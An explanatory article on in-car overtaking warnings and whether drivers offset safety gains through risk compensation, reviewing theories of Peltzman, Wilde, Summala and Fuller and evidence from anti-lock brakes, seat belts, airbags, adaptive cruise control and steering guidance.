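# Overtaking warnings, risk compensation and patient driving

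## What is an overtaking warning, and why might it fail to make drivers safer?

An overtaking warning is a signal inside a car, such as a symbol or a sound, that tells the driver it is unsafe to pass the vehicle in front. Engineers design these warnings for two-lane roads, where drivers must enter the oncoming lane to pass. Hegeman, Brookhuis and Hoogendoorn (2005) reported in *Opportunities of advanced driver assistance systems towards overtaking* that BMW was already working on a system to warn drivers against overtaking near hills and sharp bends. But Bauske and Fleig (2025), in *You Shall Not Pass*, knew of no assistant on sale for overtaking on rural roads.

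An overtaking assistant tells the driver whether it is safe to overtake now and leaves the manoeuvre to the driver. Bauske and Fleig built a prototype for a driving simulator. Its head-up display, which puts an image in the driver's line of sight, shows a warning symbol whenever the driver can see too little road to overtake safely. The system does not brake or steer the car. For example, a driver who wants to do 90 km/h may be stuck behind a truck doing 70 on a country road, where trees and a bend ahead leave only about 200 metres in view. The symbol lights up, then goes out once the road straightens.

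A blank display means that enough of the road ahead is visible, but drivers can easily misread it as meaning that no car is coming. The prototype uses the vehicles' speeds and accelerations and a 3D map to work out how much road the driver needs to see and how much is in view. It cannot detect an oncoming car 400 metres away, because the sensors in today's cars reach about 250 metres at best, so the driver still has to check for oncoming traffic.

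### The manoeuvre, step by step

Once the overtaking car starts to leave its lane, the manoeuvre has three phases: pulling out, driving alongside and returning. Hegeman and colleagues timed them by driving a car fitted with cameras at 70, 80, 90 and 100 km/h on a Dutch rural road with a 100 km/h limit. They filmed the 48 drivers who overtook it, none of whom did so when it was travelling at 100 km/h. Pulling out took 1.5 seconds on average, driving alongside 4.2 seconds and returning 2.7 seconds. They give an average of 7.8 seconds for the whole manoeuvre, slightly less than the sum of the three averages.

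*Integrating survival analysis and machine learning for modeling overtaking duration* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports longer times on a straight, sloping stretch of mountain road in Yunnan, China, filmed from a drone. The 73 complete manoeuvres took an average of 10.2 seconds and 201 metres, and ranged from 5 to nearly 16 seconds. Drivers spent an average of 7.2 seconds fully in the opposite lane, which fits with their small initial speed advantage, an average of only 11 km/h over the vehicle they passed.

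The driver behind the truck is now past the bend, the symbol has gone out, and a car is approaching far ahead. The accepted gap is the time or distance to that car when the driver decides to overtake. For the first seconds after pulling out, the driver can still brake and drop back behind the truck, though none of the 48 Dutch drivers did. The point of no return is where dropping back stops being safe and the driver has to finish overtaking. Bauske and Fleig place it where the centres of the overtaking and overtaken vehicles are level, while other researchers pick slightly different alignments.

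The required sight distance is the length of clear road a driver must be able to see to finish overtaking safely. Suppose the car averages 90 km/h, or 25 metres a second, while passing. In 8 seconds it covers 200 metres, and an oncoming car that was out of sight at the start covers another 200 at the same speed. The driver therefore needs about 400 metres of clear road to get back in time, and more for a safety margin. The required distance changes with the vehicles' speeds, the car's acceleration and the length of the truck. Bauske and Fleig cite a figure of up to 900 metres for how far ahead a car's sensors would have to detect oncoming traffic.

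The safety margin is the time left between the overtaking car and the oncoming vehicle when the manoeuvre ends. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) calculates it by dividing the distance between the two vehicles at that moment by the sum of their speeds. If 150 metres remain and both are doing 90 km/h, the margin is 3 seconds. Hegeman and colleagues proposed that an overtaking assistant should add about four seconds to the 7.8 seconds the manoeuvre takes, so that it signals that overtaking is safe only when the gap is nearly 12 seconds or longer.

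Drivers ordinarily leave less room when overtaking than driving instructors would like. The usual advice in the Netherlands is to stay two seconds behind the vehicle in front. Only one of the drivers whom Hegeman and colleagues filmed kept more than that before pulling out, and 29 were less than one second behind. On returning, 39 of the 48 left less than two seconds between themselves and the car they had just passed. Starting close behind makes some sense, since a driver who starts from further back spends longer in the oncoming lane. Of the 26 drivers whose start Hegeman and colleagues could time, 21 were crossing the centre line within a second of the last oncoming vehicle going by, so they had evidently decided to overtake before the gap opened.

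### Why drivers misjudge the gap

The difficult part of overtaking is estimating how far away the oncoming vehicle is and how fast it is approaching. Nothing else in driving gives much practice at this. Hegeman and colleagues considered this estimate the hardest part of the manoeuvre. They noted that people are generally poor at judging distance and speed, and even worse at judging the speed of oncoming vehicles.

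A simulator experiment shows one way the judgement goes wrong. Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2024, *In the driver's mind*) put 30 people aged 18 to 35 behind a car that slowed to 45 km/h. As each participant pulled out to look, an oncoming car appeared, either 240 or 280 metres away and either 6 or 10 seconds from reaching them. Participants overtook more often when the oncoming car was further away, when it would take longer to reach them and when they were driving faster.

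For safety, the time is what counts most. Yet distance had the larger effect on their decisions, although the two distances were only 40 metres apart. Combining the coefficients that Mohammad and colleagues report, a typical participant would take the 280-metre gap with the car 6 seconds away a little over half the time, and the 240-metre gap with the car 10 seconds away only about a third of the time. In other words, the more dangerous gap was the more tempting one. (That is arithmetic on a fitted model, which may smooth over what people did in each condition.)

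Some of the oncoming cars also braked hard for two seconds, losing 36 km/h, and then sped up again. Mohammad and colleagues found no evidence that this affected what participants decided or how long they took to decide. They suspect that people cannot see such changes at that distance, though the simulator's screen may have been too coarse to show them.

*Assessing Driving Risk at the Second Phase of Overtaking on Two-Lane Highways* describes the decision to overtake as a choice between staying behind, which is undesirable, and overtaking, which is risky. That choice itself pushes drivers towards risk. Young novice drivers do worst at it, with a share of overtaking crashes about twice that of older and more experienced drivers.

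### How many people die

Overtaking causes a larger share of road deaths than of crashes. In 2025, the Polish police attributed about 4% of crashes (892) and nearly 8% of road deaths (128 of 1,660) to improper overtaking. That is one death for every seven such crashes, compared with one for every thirteen crashes of all kinds. The reason, according to the British safety charity RoSPA, is that the speeds of both vehicles combine in a head-on collision.

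Elsewhere in Europe the share of deaths is lower or similar:

- In Austria, the interior ministry (BMI) named overtaking as the cause of 3.7% of the 381 fatal crashes in 2025, or about 14 of them.
- In Switzerland, ASTRA's *Strassenverkehrsunfall-Statistik* lists 9 of 214 deaths in 2025 under overtaking and lane changes. It puts head-on collisions, with 25 deaths, in a separate category, so the 9 may be too few.
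- In Germany, according to the motoring club ADAC, overtaking errors made up 3% of the causes attributed to car drivers in injury crashes in 2016, and 6% in fatal ones.

These figures cover all roads, including city streets and motorways. The share can be far higher on rural two-lane roads. Shi and colleagues cite a study of such roads in Iran in which overtaking accounted for about a fifth of crashes and up to half of deaths.

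All of these counts depend on what a police officer writes down. Hegeman and colleagues noted that most crash reports give a single cause. If a driver followed a truck too closely while waiting to pass and hit it from behind, the officer may record the cause as inattention and not mention overtaking. They concluded that official figures probably understate the number of overtaking crashes.

### What a driver might do with the warning

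Suppose now that the driver behind the truck has had the warning symbol for a few months. Three outcomes are possible.

The driver may heed the warning and take less risk, as the designers hope, by staying behind the truck at the bend and pulling out later, when they can see farther ahead.

An overtaking warning may also have no effect. A driver who would never have overtaken before the bend gains nothing from a symbol that advises against it, and a driver determined to pass can ignore the warning, as some drivers ignore the law. Hegeman and colleagues saw drivers overtake on Dutch road sections where it was forbidden, at roughly 5 to 15% of the rate on sections where it was allowed.

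The driver may also come to rely on the system and take more risk. When the warning symbol goes out, the driver may take the blank display to mean the road is clear, look more briefly and pull out in front of a car they would have seen with a more careful look. Hegeman and colleagues similarly worried that a driver who gets help with one part of the manoeuvre may then fail at another.

Behavioural adaptation is any change in road users' behaviour that follows a change to the vehicle, the road or the rules, and that the people who made the change did not intend. It can raise or lower safety. For example, after months with the symbol, a driver may start leaving more room behind trucks on every road. Risk compensation is the kind of behavioural adaptation in which people take more risk because they feel safer, as when a driver trusts the blank display and pulls out into a gap that once seemed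 too short. A driver who waits because the symbol is lit is doing neither, since the designers intended that response.

Patient driving is waiting behind a slower vehicle until overtaking is safe. It delays drivers less than most impatient drivers probably think. In a comparison described by ADAC, drivers who overtook as often as they safely could saved about a minute and a half over 20 km compared with drivers who never overtook. Waiting is also common. Hegeman and colleagues used traffic counts from two Dutch roads to calculate how often drivers would overtake if everyone who caught up with a slower vehicle passed it. The actual number of overtakings was never more than 16% of the calculated number. The calculation overstates how many drivers want to overtake, because it includes those who are only slightly faster than the car in front, but drivers clearly do a great deal of waiting without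 any warning.

Studies usually measure patience as following time, the number of seconds a driver stays behind the slower vehicle, which can hide risk compensation. The driver behind the truck might wait 40 seconds instead of 20 while the symbol is lit, then accept a 7-second gap once the symbol goes out, when they previously needed at least 10 seconds. Measured by following time, that driver has become more patient, despite overtaking in a smaller gap.

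## Why would a driver who is warned take more risk?

Researchers suspected that drivers offset safety improvements by taking more risk long before electronic warnings existed. In 1938 the American researchers James Gibson and Laurence Crooks wrote that better brakes alone would not make driving safer, because drivers soon learn the shorter stopping distance and leave only the same relative margin as before. A decade later the British statistician Reuben Smeed agreed that drivers would nearly always offset some of the benefit, but saw no reason why they should offset all of it. The traffic safety researcher Leonard Evans quotes both in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a book chapter on the Science Serving Society website.

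Researchers still disagree about how much drivers compensate for safety measures, and why. The reason matters here because a seat belt only helps in a crash, while a warning works by changing what the driver does. A theory of why belted drivers become careless may therefore explain little about drivers who get warnings.

### Spending safety on speed

In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that US safety rules had made accidents less harmful to drivers and that drivers had responded by taking more risk. In *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment* (1993), Keeler traces the idea to Lester Lave and W. E. Weber, who proposed it in 1970. Driving faster saves time but makes a crash more likely. If a new car protects its occupants better, a driver may accept a speed that used to seem too dangerous for the time it saved.

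That reasoning doesn't determine how much of the added safety drivers will give up. A perfectly rational driver would trade some of it for saved time and keep the rest. But Peltzman estimated from US death statistics that drivers had given up all of it. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the conclusion that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". According to Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), Peltzman believed that extra deaths among pedestrians and other people outside cars had offset the lives saved inside them.

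Peltzman's account fits a seat belt well, since a belt makes almost any crash less harmful to the wearer. An overtaking warning changes how likely the driver thinks a head-on collision is, but not how severe it would be. The estimate rises when the symbol comes on and may fall when it goes out. The effect depends on the mistakes the driver was making before. Drivers who passed too readily near bends will do so less, and those who hung back on straights where they could have passed safely will overtake more.

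### A thermostat for risk

Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, went further than Peltzman. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), he argued that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on its target level of risk, which is the amount of risk people accept in exchange for what they get from driving. This target depends on the benefits and costs they see in both risky and careful behaviour.

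Drivers compare the risk they perceive with their target level of risk and adjust when the two differ. They can drive differently, switch to another form of transport or stay at home. Their choices produce the next year's accidents, which change how dangerous the roads seem, and drivers adjust again. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares this loop to a thermostat. Safer roads and cars are like a change in the weather outside, which may alter the room's temperature for a while before the thermostat brings it back to the setting. Only changing the setting changes the average. Wilde's claim concerns accidents per hour on the road, or per head of population, so accidents per kilometre can still fall.

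If Wilde is right, then, neither a belt nor a warning should have a lasting effect unless it changes the risk people are willing to accept. But the thermostat comparison has an important exception. A thermometer that always reads too high or too low keeps the room at the wrong temperature, and the ILO article allows that people who consistently misjudge a risk will likewise run more or less of it than they want to. Drivers judge the distance and speed of oncoming cars badly. If they also underrate the danger of overtaking, a warning that corrects them could bring a lasting reduction in crashes even under Wilde's theory. A seat belt cannot do that, because it gives the driver no information about the road.

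### Driving without feeling any risk

The Finnish psychologists Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala doubted that drivers usually weigh up risk at all. In *A model for the role of motivational factors in drivers' decision making* (1974), they described how a driver's desire to do something competes with the risk the driver feels in doing it. According to the zero-risk theory that grew out of this model, drivers normally satisfy their desires without feeling any risk of an accident. They feel fear, which serves as a warning, only when they approach the limit of what feels safe.

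A driver's internal alarm becomes less sensitive with experience. Evans retells Summala's example of a driver who takes a curve slightly below what seems the highest safe speed. Each time nothing happens, the driver learns that the speed was fine, and over the months the speed creeps up without ever feeling more dangerous. *The zero-risk theory and overtaking decisions*, by Summala and Näätänen, applies the same idea to overtaking. As the fear threshold shifts, drivers start to leave margins that are too short and make objectively dangerous manoeuvres out of habit. Summala's remedy was an outside limit, such as an enforced speed limit, because the consequences of learning from error are too serious.

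A seat belt should make little difference to a driver who already feels no danger of crashing, because it can't make them feel any safer. A lit warning symbol works more like a speed limit, alerting drivers who no longer sense danger themselves. A blank display is more worrying because it may remove any unease the driver still had, leaving nothing to hold them back from passing the truck.

The psychologist Ray Fuller argued in *A Conceptualization of Driving Behaviour as Threat Avoidance* (1984) that a driver's response to a danger signal depends on the rewards and punishments attached to the alternatives. Waiting behind a truck is mildly unpleasant every time. Ignoring the warning symbol is almost always harmless, because too little road in view does not mean that a car is coming. Each time a driver ignores the symbol and saves a minute, the driver learns to ignore it.

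Fuller later proposed that drivers keep the difficulty of the task steady, speeding up when driving gets easy and slowing down when it gets hard. Difficulty depends on how far the driver's capability exceeds the demands of the road, the traffic and the speed. Fuller and two colleagues showed people video clips of roads at speeds that rose in steps of 5 mph. Ratings of difficulty and of how risky the driving felt both rose steadily with speed, but estimates of the chance of a crash rose only above a certain speed. The risk drivers say they feel may therefore be mostly a sense of how hard they are working.

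On this view, wearing a seat belt should not change how people drive, because it makes driving no easier. An overtaking assistant takes over part of a hard judgement, and the driver may use the spare capacity to pass more often, drive faster or think about something else. Peltzman's account suggests the opposite order, with a larger response to the belt than to the assistant.

### How much of the benefit is lost

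Evans offered a way to compare such responses without first settling what causes them:

actual effect = (1 + f) × engineering effect

The engineering effect is how much a measure would change safety if behaviour stayed the same, and f is the feedback from behaviour. Suppose engineers expect an overtaking assistant to cut overtaking crashes by 20%.

- If f = 0, behaviour does not change and crashes fall by the full 20%.
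- If f = -0.5, drivers use up half the benefit and crashes fall by 10%.
- If f = -1, nothing remains. Risk homeostasis implies this value in the long run.
- If f = -1.25, the result is (1 - 1.25) × 20% = -5%, so crashes rise by 5%.

The value of f can also be positive. If the symbol reminded drivers of the danger and made them more careful on passes where it stayed off, f might be 0.25 and crashes would fall by 25%.

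The formula is hard to apply to warnings. A warning has no effect if behaviour stays the same, so the engineering effect has to mean something like the effect if drivers waited whenever the symbol was on and otherwise drove as before. With that definition, f = -1 could mean that drivers heeded the symbol but took bigger risks elsewhere, which is risk compensation, or that they ignored it. Similarly, Evans avoided the term "risk compensation" because it assumes an explanation for the effect it names.

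An experiment Evans ran with a colleague in 1976 comes fairly close to overtaking. Drivers sat in a stationary car at a crossing on private roads and chose the last moment at which they would still cross in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters could switch the car between normal and restricted acceleration. Normal acceleration would have added 0.50 seconds to the safety margin if drivers had chosen the same gaps, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. They used up about three-quarters of the gain, which makes f about -0.74 if the margin is the measure of safety.

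Evans also reports a warning for which f seems to have been below -1. Israeli traffic lights blinked green for the last two or three seconds before yellow to give drivers time to stop, but crashes increased. Evans suspects that drivers used the extra information to get through before the red. Researchers who filmed the junctions concluded that the blinking put drivers under more pressure when deciding and increased the potential for error. Some drivers probably decided early to go, changed their minds and were hit from behind.

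### A test with overtaking drivers

In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor tested Wilde's theory on overtaking. They put 70 people in a driving simulator, half of them aged 18 to 30 and half aged 45 to 60. Everyone drove in two conditions, in an order that varied between participants. The cars ahead drove at 20 to 30 mph in one condition and 30 to 40 mph in the other, while oncoming cars kept the same speed in both. Passing a faster car takes longer and leaves less time to spare, so the researchers counted the 30 to 40 mph condition as riskier. If participants had overtaken the same way in both conditions, they should have crashed more in the riskier one.

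In the riskier condition, people hit other vehicles less often, pulled out less often with an oncoming car in view and abandoned fewer overtakes. But they also drove faster and followed the car ahead more closely, so they had not become more careful in general. Hoyes and colleagues concluded that people had adjusted the particular behaviour that had become more dangerous within ten minutes, and had overcompensated. They called this the clearest support so far for risk homeostasis. The result is troubling for designers of overtaking assistants because people took more chances and hit more cars when passing was easier.

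Part of the drop in risky overtakes may just reflect fewer occasions for them, because a driver has less reason to pass a car doing 40 mph than one doing 20, and also catches up with fewer such cars. Hoyes and colleagues discuss this problem and point out that, in other work with the same simulator, people went on overtaking as long as the car ahead did no more than 40 mph. They also report that two people in a pilot study found the faster traffic more hazardous, though two is a small number. The average time to spare would be a better check, because it does not depend on how often people overtook, but the difference in time to spare fell just short of significance.

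(The published significance levels are also one-sided, which halves them. By an ordinary two-sided test the drop in collisions during overtaking would not be significant. The drop in all collisions with other vehicles still would be.)

It is also hard to say what result would have counted against Wilde's theory. It allows people to take more or less risk than their target level at first, and Hoyes and colleagues admit that any short-term finding could have been reconciled with it. Their experiment is decent evidence that drivers adapt to how hard overtaking is, but it was far too short to show them settling at a fixed level of risk.

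### Is there really a target?

The main criticism of Wilde's theory is that nobody can measure the target. Evans points out that perceived risk can explain behaviour only if researchers can measure it separately from that behaviour. If they infer it from crash rates, using it to explain crash rates is circular. Fuller's account has a milder version of the same problem. Nobody has established how wide a driver's preferred range of difficulty is, so researchers can always count a driver who does not react to a change as still within it.

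Wilde's side replies with cases in which people changed their behaviour after their perception of danger changed. When Sweden and Iceland switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, serious accidents dropped sharply, then returned to their earlier trend once people found that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. Wilde uses the example again in *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety* (2002), a debate with his critics Robertson and Pless. The switches are good evidence that drivers respond to the risk they perceive, but they don't show that drivers have a target level of risk, because people would also have drifted back to their old habits if they had simply got used to the new side.

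Evans also argues that risk has plainly not stayed level, and he compares the continuing debate to one about whether the earth is flat. US road deaths per distance travelled were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988, so deaths per hour of driving could have stayed the same only if average speeds had risen more than tenfold. The ILO article answers that accidents per head of population showed no downward trend over the century, after allowing for periods of high unemployment, when people accept less risk. That may be so, but the theory is hard to disprove if its supporters can switch from risk per hour to risk per head and adjust the target level of risk for the economy.

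Research on Peltzman's theory also offers little evidence of complete compensation. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that drivers did offset some of the benefit of safety regulation, but that the engineering effects appeared to be much larger than this response. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Smeed's guess from 1949 has held up rather well, since drivers often take back part of a safety gain but only occasionally all of it or more.

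### Why a smaller margin can be harmless

Even when drivers respond to help by leaving smaller gaps, they may be no less safe, because someone who can judge a gap more accurately needs less room for error.

In this example with illustrative numbers, a driver wants to finish overtaking with at least 1 second to spare on 97.5% of passes. The driver's errors in judging gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, so about a third of them are larger than 2 seconds. The driver therefore has to aim for a margin of 1 + 1.96 × 2 seconds, or about 5 seconds. If better information cuts the standard deviation to 0.5 seconds, a margin of 1 + 1.96 × 0.5 seconds, or about 2 seconds, is enough.

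When the average margin shrinks from 5 seconds to 2, the driver still has at least 1 second to spare on 97.5% of passes, though an observer at the roadside might well conclude that the driver had become reckless. The chance of running out of time, so that somebody has to brake or swerve, falls from about 1 in 150 to less than 1 in 25,000. The driver would have to aim for a margin of only about 1.2 seconds to bring that chance back up to 1 in 150. To tell whether shorter accepted gaps mean more risk, researchers therefore also need to know how accurately drivers were judging those gaps.

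A warned driver who leaves a smaller margin could still be taking more risk, for two reasons. First, some errors, such as failing to notice the oncoming car at all, don't fit a bell curve, and a 2-second margin leaves enough time to recover from them less often than a 5-second one. Second, the system's information may not help with the judgement the driver is making. Bauske and Fleig's prototype cannot detect a distant oncoming car, so it doesn't reduce the driver's error in judging that car. A driver who trims the margin because the display is blank is therefore taking more risk.

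### When drivers compensate

The cases that Evans collected suggest when drivers are likely to respond to a safety measure.

Drivers have to notice a safety change before they respond to it. Evans knew of no safety change invisible to road users that had produced a measurable response from them. Few drivers know whether their doors contain steel beams, and those who do can hardly feel the beams while driving. Evans raised the same objection to Peltzman's result, because most of the regulations Peltzman studied concerned parts of the car that drivers barely notice.

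Drivers also have to gain something by changing how they drive. They use better brakes, tyres or headlights to go faster or relax. People seem to respond little to measures that matter only after a crash has begun, such as belts and helmets. Evans's explanation is that a likely small penalty sways people more than a remote chance of death, so the prospect of a $20 fine does more to hold speeds down than the higher risk of dying.

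Drivers must also be free to adjust. They mostly set their own pace, so they can easily respond to added safety by driving faster. They have less freedom in some places, such as junctions. Most drivers know that junctions are more dangerous than the road in between, but they can do little to even out the difference, just as a pilot can do little to make landing as safe as cruising.

An overtaking assistant meets all these conditions, though not equally at every moment. The driver can hardly miss the symbol, and the system leaves the manoeuvre entirely to the driver. But while the symbol is on, it only advises against something the driver wants to do, so the driver gains nothing that would encourage more risk. The gain comes when the symbol goes out, so if drivers do compensate, they will probably do it then.

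In a review of driver assistance, *Behavioural adaptation in response to driving assistance technologies*, Wege, Pereira and colleagues (2013) found changes in behaviour that ranged from safer to less safe. Another review, *Literature Review of Behavioral Adaptations to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* by Sullivan, Flannagan and colleagues (2016), attributes harmful changes to drivers misunderstanding what a system can do, especially when it reaches its limits so rarely that they have little chance to learn them. On a quiet country road, a driver could take a blank display to mean "no car coming" for weeks before that turned out to be wrong.

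## Have drivers taken more risk when cars were made to protect them?

The best-known evidence that drivers compensate for safer cars comes from anti-lock brakes. When hard braking is about to lock the wheels, the system releases and reapplies the brakes many times a second, so the driver can still steer and, on many surfaces, the car stops sooner. One German engineer predicted that crashes with injuries or heavy damage would fall by 10 to 15% if every car in Germany had the system, according to *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation* in Issues in Science and Technology.

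### Taxis with better brakes

Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested whether any such benefit would last. Their paper, *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, starts from Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, which implies that better brakes can't reduce accidents for long. They randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with and without anti-lock brakes. The cars were otherwise identical, according to a review by Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road safety research centre. They collected accident data for 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

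The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than those without, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. Their drivers also drove faster, took curves more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and braked extremely hard more often. In a further year of records, the two groups had accidents at similar rates and of similar severity, but the drivers with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the system should have helped most. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, such as paying less attention because they felt safer.

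Random assignment makes this a strong study, because cautious or reckless drivers could not choose the car that suited them. But taxi drivers have more to gain from speed than most people, and a single fleet probably has too few crashes to reveal a real reduction of 10%. Evans (1998), in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, took the Munich results to mean that the brakes had reduced harm overall, because the crashes they seemed to cause were less severe than those they seemed to prevent. However, severity did not differ in the further year of records, which is hard to reconcile with this interpretation.

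In Norway, Sagberg and colleagues filmed 213 taxis on their way to Oslo airport and gave the drivers a questionnaire when they arrived. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid reports that drivers with anti-lock brakes stayed an average of 2.2 seconds behind the vehicle in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for the others, which is about 13 metres closer at 80 km/h. They drove no faster, although heavy traffic may have prevented it. The results fit the researchers' hypothesis that drivers compensate more for equipment that prevents crashes than for equipment, such as airbags, that only reduces injuries.

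The Oslo drivers were not randomly assigned to their cars, so those with anti-lock brakes may have differed in other ways. Their average gap was still longer than the two seconds that Dutch driving instructors recommend. The study is good evidence that drivers with better brakes follow more closely, but it doesn't show whether they crash more.

### What the crash records showed

Early insurance figures fit the Munich result. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body of US insurers, compared 1991 car models without anti-lock brakes with the 1992 versions that had them. Owners made about 8 claims per 100 vehicles in both years' models, averaging $2,215 without anti-lock brakes and $2,293 with them. Issues in Science and Technology concluded that drivers had traded the whole safety benefit for mobility. But the figures would also be similar if hard braking rarely decided the outcome of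 an ordinary crash.

Evans looked for an effect of anti-lock brakes on wet roads, where they should matter most, using police records from five US states on seven General Motors models that gained the brakes as standard in 1992. In Texas, the cars with anti-lock brakes had 579 crashes on wet roads and 3,118 on dry ones, a ratio of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the 1991 versions. Other makes of car also had a lower ratio in 1992, so part of the drop was not due to the brakes. After correcting for this, Evans found that the cars with anti-lock brakes had an 18% lower crash risk on wet roads relative to dry ones in Texas, and a 10% lower risk in the five states combined.

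A ratio like this can't rule out compensation, because it falls if wet-road crashes become rarer, but also if drivers take more risks on dry roads and crash there more often.

A second comparison covered rear-end crashes. On wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to hit the vehicle ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. This increase does not necessarily mean that their drivers took more risk, since a car that stops quickly is harder for an ordinary car behind it to avoid. On dry roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were an estimated 23% more likely to hit a moving vehicle ahead, and the researchers suspected that their drivers were following more closely or driving faster. This is weak evidence, because the estimate had a margin of error of 15 percentage points.

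The longest record comes from the US road safety agency NHTSA. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, compared cars with and without anti-lock brakes using crashes from 1995 to 2007. For passenger cars, they estimated that the brakes had these effects:

- Fatal crashes of all kinds fell by 1%, which is indistinguishable from no change.
- Fatal crashes in which the car ran off the road rose by 9%, and by 34% on wet, snowy or icy roads.
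- Fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or animals fell by 13%.
- Collisions with other vehicles in which the car's driver was at fault fell by 17%, and by 37% on wet, snowy or icy roads. These figures include crashes without deaths.
- Crashes of all kinds, fatal or not, fell by 6%.

Risk compensation is one possible explanation for the cars that ran off the road. Another is that many drivers did not at first know how to use the brakes. In one of the first accidents involving the system, a police officer in a high-speed chase felt the pedal vibrate and took his foot off it. Campaigns in the mid-1990s taught drivers to keep pressing, and the increase in fatal run-off-road crashes shrank from 28% in the early data to 9%. A British survey by the transport research organisation TRL found more accidents among older men and women with anti-lock brakes, even those who understood the system.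 TRL suggested that younger men may be better able to press the pedal hard enough. Kahane and Dang found no convincing explanation for the remaining 9% increase.

Evans's formula gives a rough estimate of the loss, where f is the share of the engineering effect that behaviour adds or takes away. Kahane and Dang found that injury crashes fell by about as much as all crashes, or roughly 6%. If the German forecast of 10 to 15% was right, f was between -0.4 and -0.6, so about half the expected benefit was lost. Some of that loss came from drivers misusing the brakes, and the forecast may have been too optimistic. The later data therefore suggest that drivers offset at most part of the benefit by taking more risk, not all of it as the Munich study implied.

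### Seat belts and airbags

Researchers can study seat belts under controlled conditions, because the same person can drive with and without one. Streff and Geller found that people who started driving a go-kart around a track without a belt and then put one on drove significantly faster. Janssen found that people who normally went without a belt sped up on a 105 km motorway route in the Netherlands when they had to wear one. In a follow-up, new wearers still drove faster and tended to follow more closely.

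Both results, which Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid describes, concern people who had just noticed a change. They fit Evans's view that drivers respond only to what they notice, but they are little evidence of how someone who has worn a belt since childhood would behave. Dulisse re-examined British data on other road users and found them consistent with a 7 to 13% rise in injuries to pedestrians and cyclists after belts became compulsory. That would be a real harm, though far from the complete offset that Peltzman proposed.

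The evidence on airbags is weaker. Hoffer and Millner looked at insurance claims for 21 car models that gained a driver's airbag as standard in 1991. If drivers had not changed, injury claims should have fallen relative to those for other cars, but they rose for 16 of the models. When Hoffer and other colleagues extended the work to 1993, airbags appeared to increase claims in two of the four year-to-year comparisons and made no difference in the other two. They also found that drivers of cars with airbags had started an unusually large share of the fatal crashes in Virginia in 1993.

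Airbags can cause minor injuries themselves, which would raise the number of claims without any change in driving. The people who bought the first cars with airbags may also have differed from other drivers. Another study, cited by the Israeli researchers discussed below, attributed the apparent harm from airbags to this self-selection and found no evidence that drivers had offset the benefit.

### Adaptive cruise control

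Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver chooses and slows the car to keep a set gap from a slower vehicle ahead. It is mainly a comfort feature, but it should also make driving safer by preventing people from following too closely.

In a simulator study by Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis, drivers with adaptive cruise control drove faster, came closer to the vehicle ahead and braked harder in an emergency. Their usual driving style made little difference. Other studies found no such response. One from 2014, cited in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026), detected no significant change in speed or in the gap to the vehicle ahead.

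Researchers agree more that adaptive cruise control slows drivers' reactions. Rudin-Brown and Parker had 18 people drive on a closed track and press the brake whenever the brake lights of the car ahead came on. With adaptive cruise control, they responded within a safe time about a third less often. In a simulator study, drivers approached a stationary queue, which the system was not designed to detect. Those using it braked too late and crashed more often than those driving without it, even though the researcher had told them about its limits. When Stanton and colleagues made the system fail, 4 of 12 drivers hit the car in front.

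These drivers had handed part of the task to the system and were slow to take it back, which does not necessarily mean they chose to take more risk. This is still behavioural adaptation, but relying too much on a system needs a different remedy from using it to go faster. The early systems also had blind spots that drivers could learn about, so these crash rates may not apply to later ones.

### Does steering guidance lead drivers to speed?

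A Delft experiment shows more clearly how a design can tempt people to speed. Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017), in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, studied a system that applies a gentle force to the steering wheel to keep the car in the middle of its lane. The driver can follow the force or steer against it. The system predicts the car's position 0.7 seconds ahead and pushes harder the further off course that position is.

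Twenty-four people aged 23 to 52 drove a simulated car 1.8 metres wide along 13.9 km of curving road, in a lane only 2.2 metres wide with cones on both sides. Melman and colleagues asked them to drive normally but hit as few cones as possible. Everyone drove under four conditions, in an order that varied between participants:

| Condition | Average speed (km/h) | Time above 125 km/h | Time outside the lane |
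|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 105.7 | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Continuous guidance | 113.3 | 23.8% | 3.4% |
| Continuous guidance that fades out between 125 and 130 km/h | 106.4 | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| Guidance only when the car is heading more than 20 cm off centre | 108.3 | 13.4% | 3.9% |

With continuous guidance, people drove more than 7 km/h faster, which gives a car about 15% more energy in a crash. They also spent less than half as much time outside the lane, so they may not have been worse off overall. They rated the drive as much less demanding, which fits Fuller's idea that drivers speed up when the task gets easier.

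Melman and colleagues then found that the speeding was avoidable. Neither of the redesigned systems significantly increased speed, and both kept most or all of the improvement in lane-keeping. One took the help away from anyone who drove too fast, so there was little to gain by speeding. The other left drivers to steer for themselves until they made a sizeable error. Drivers did not find this version significantly easier than driving without guidance, which may be why they did not drive significantly faster with it. With only 24 people, though, the experiment could have missed a small increase in speed.

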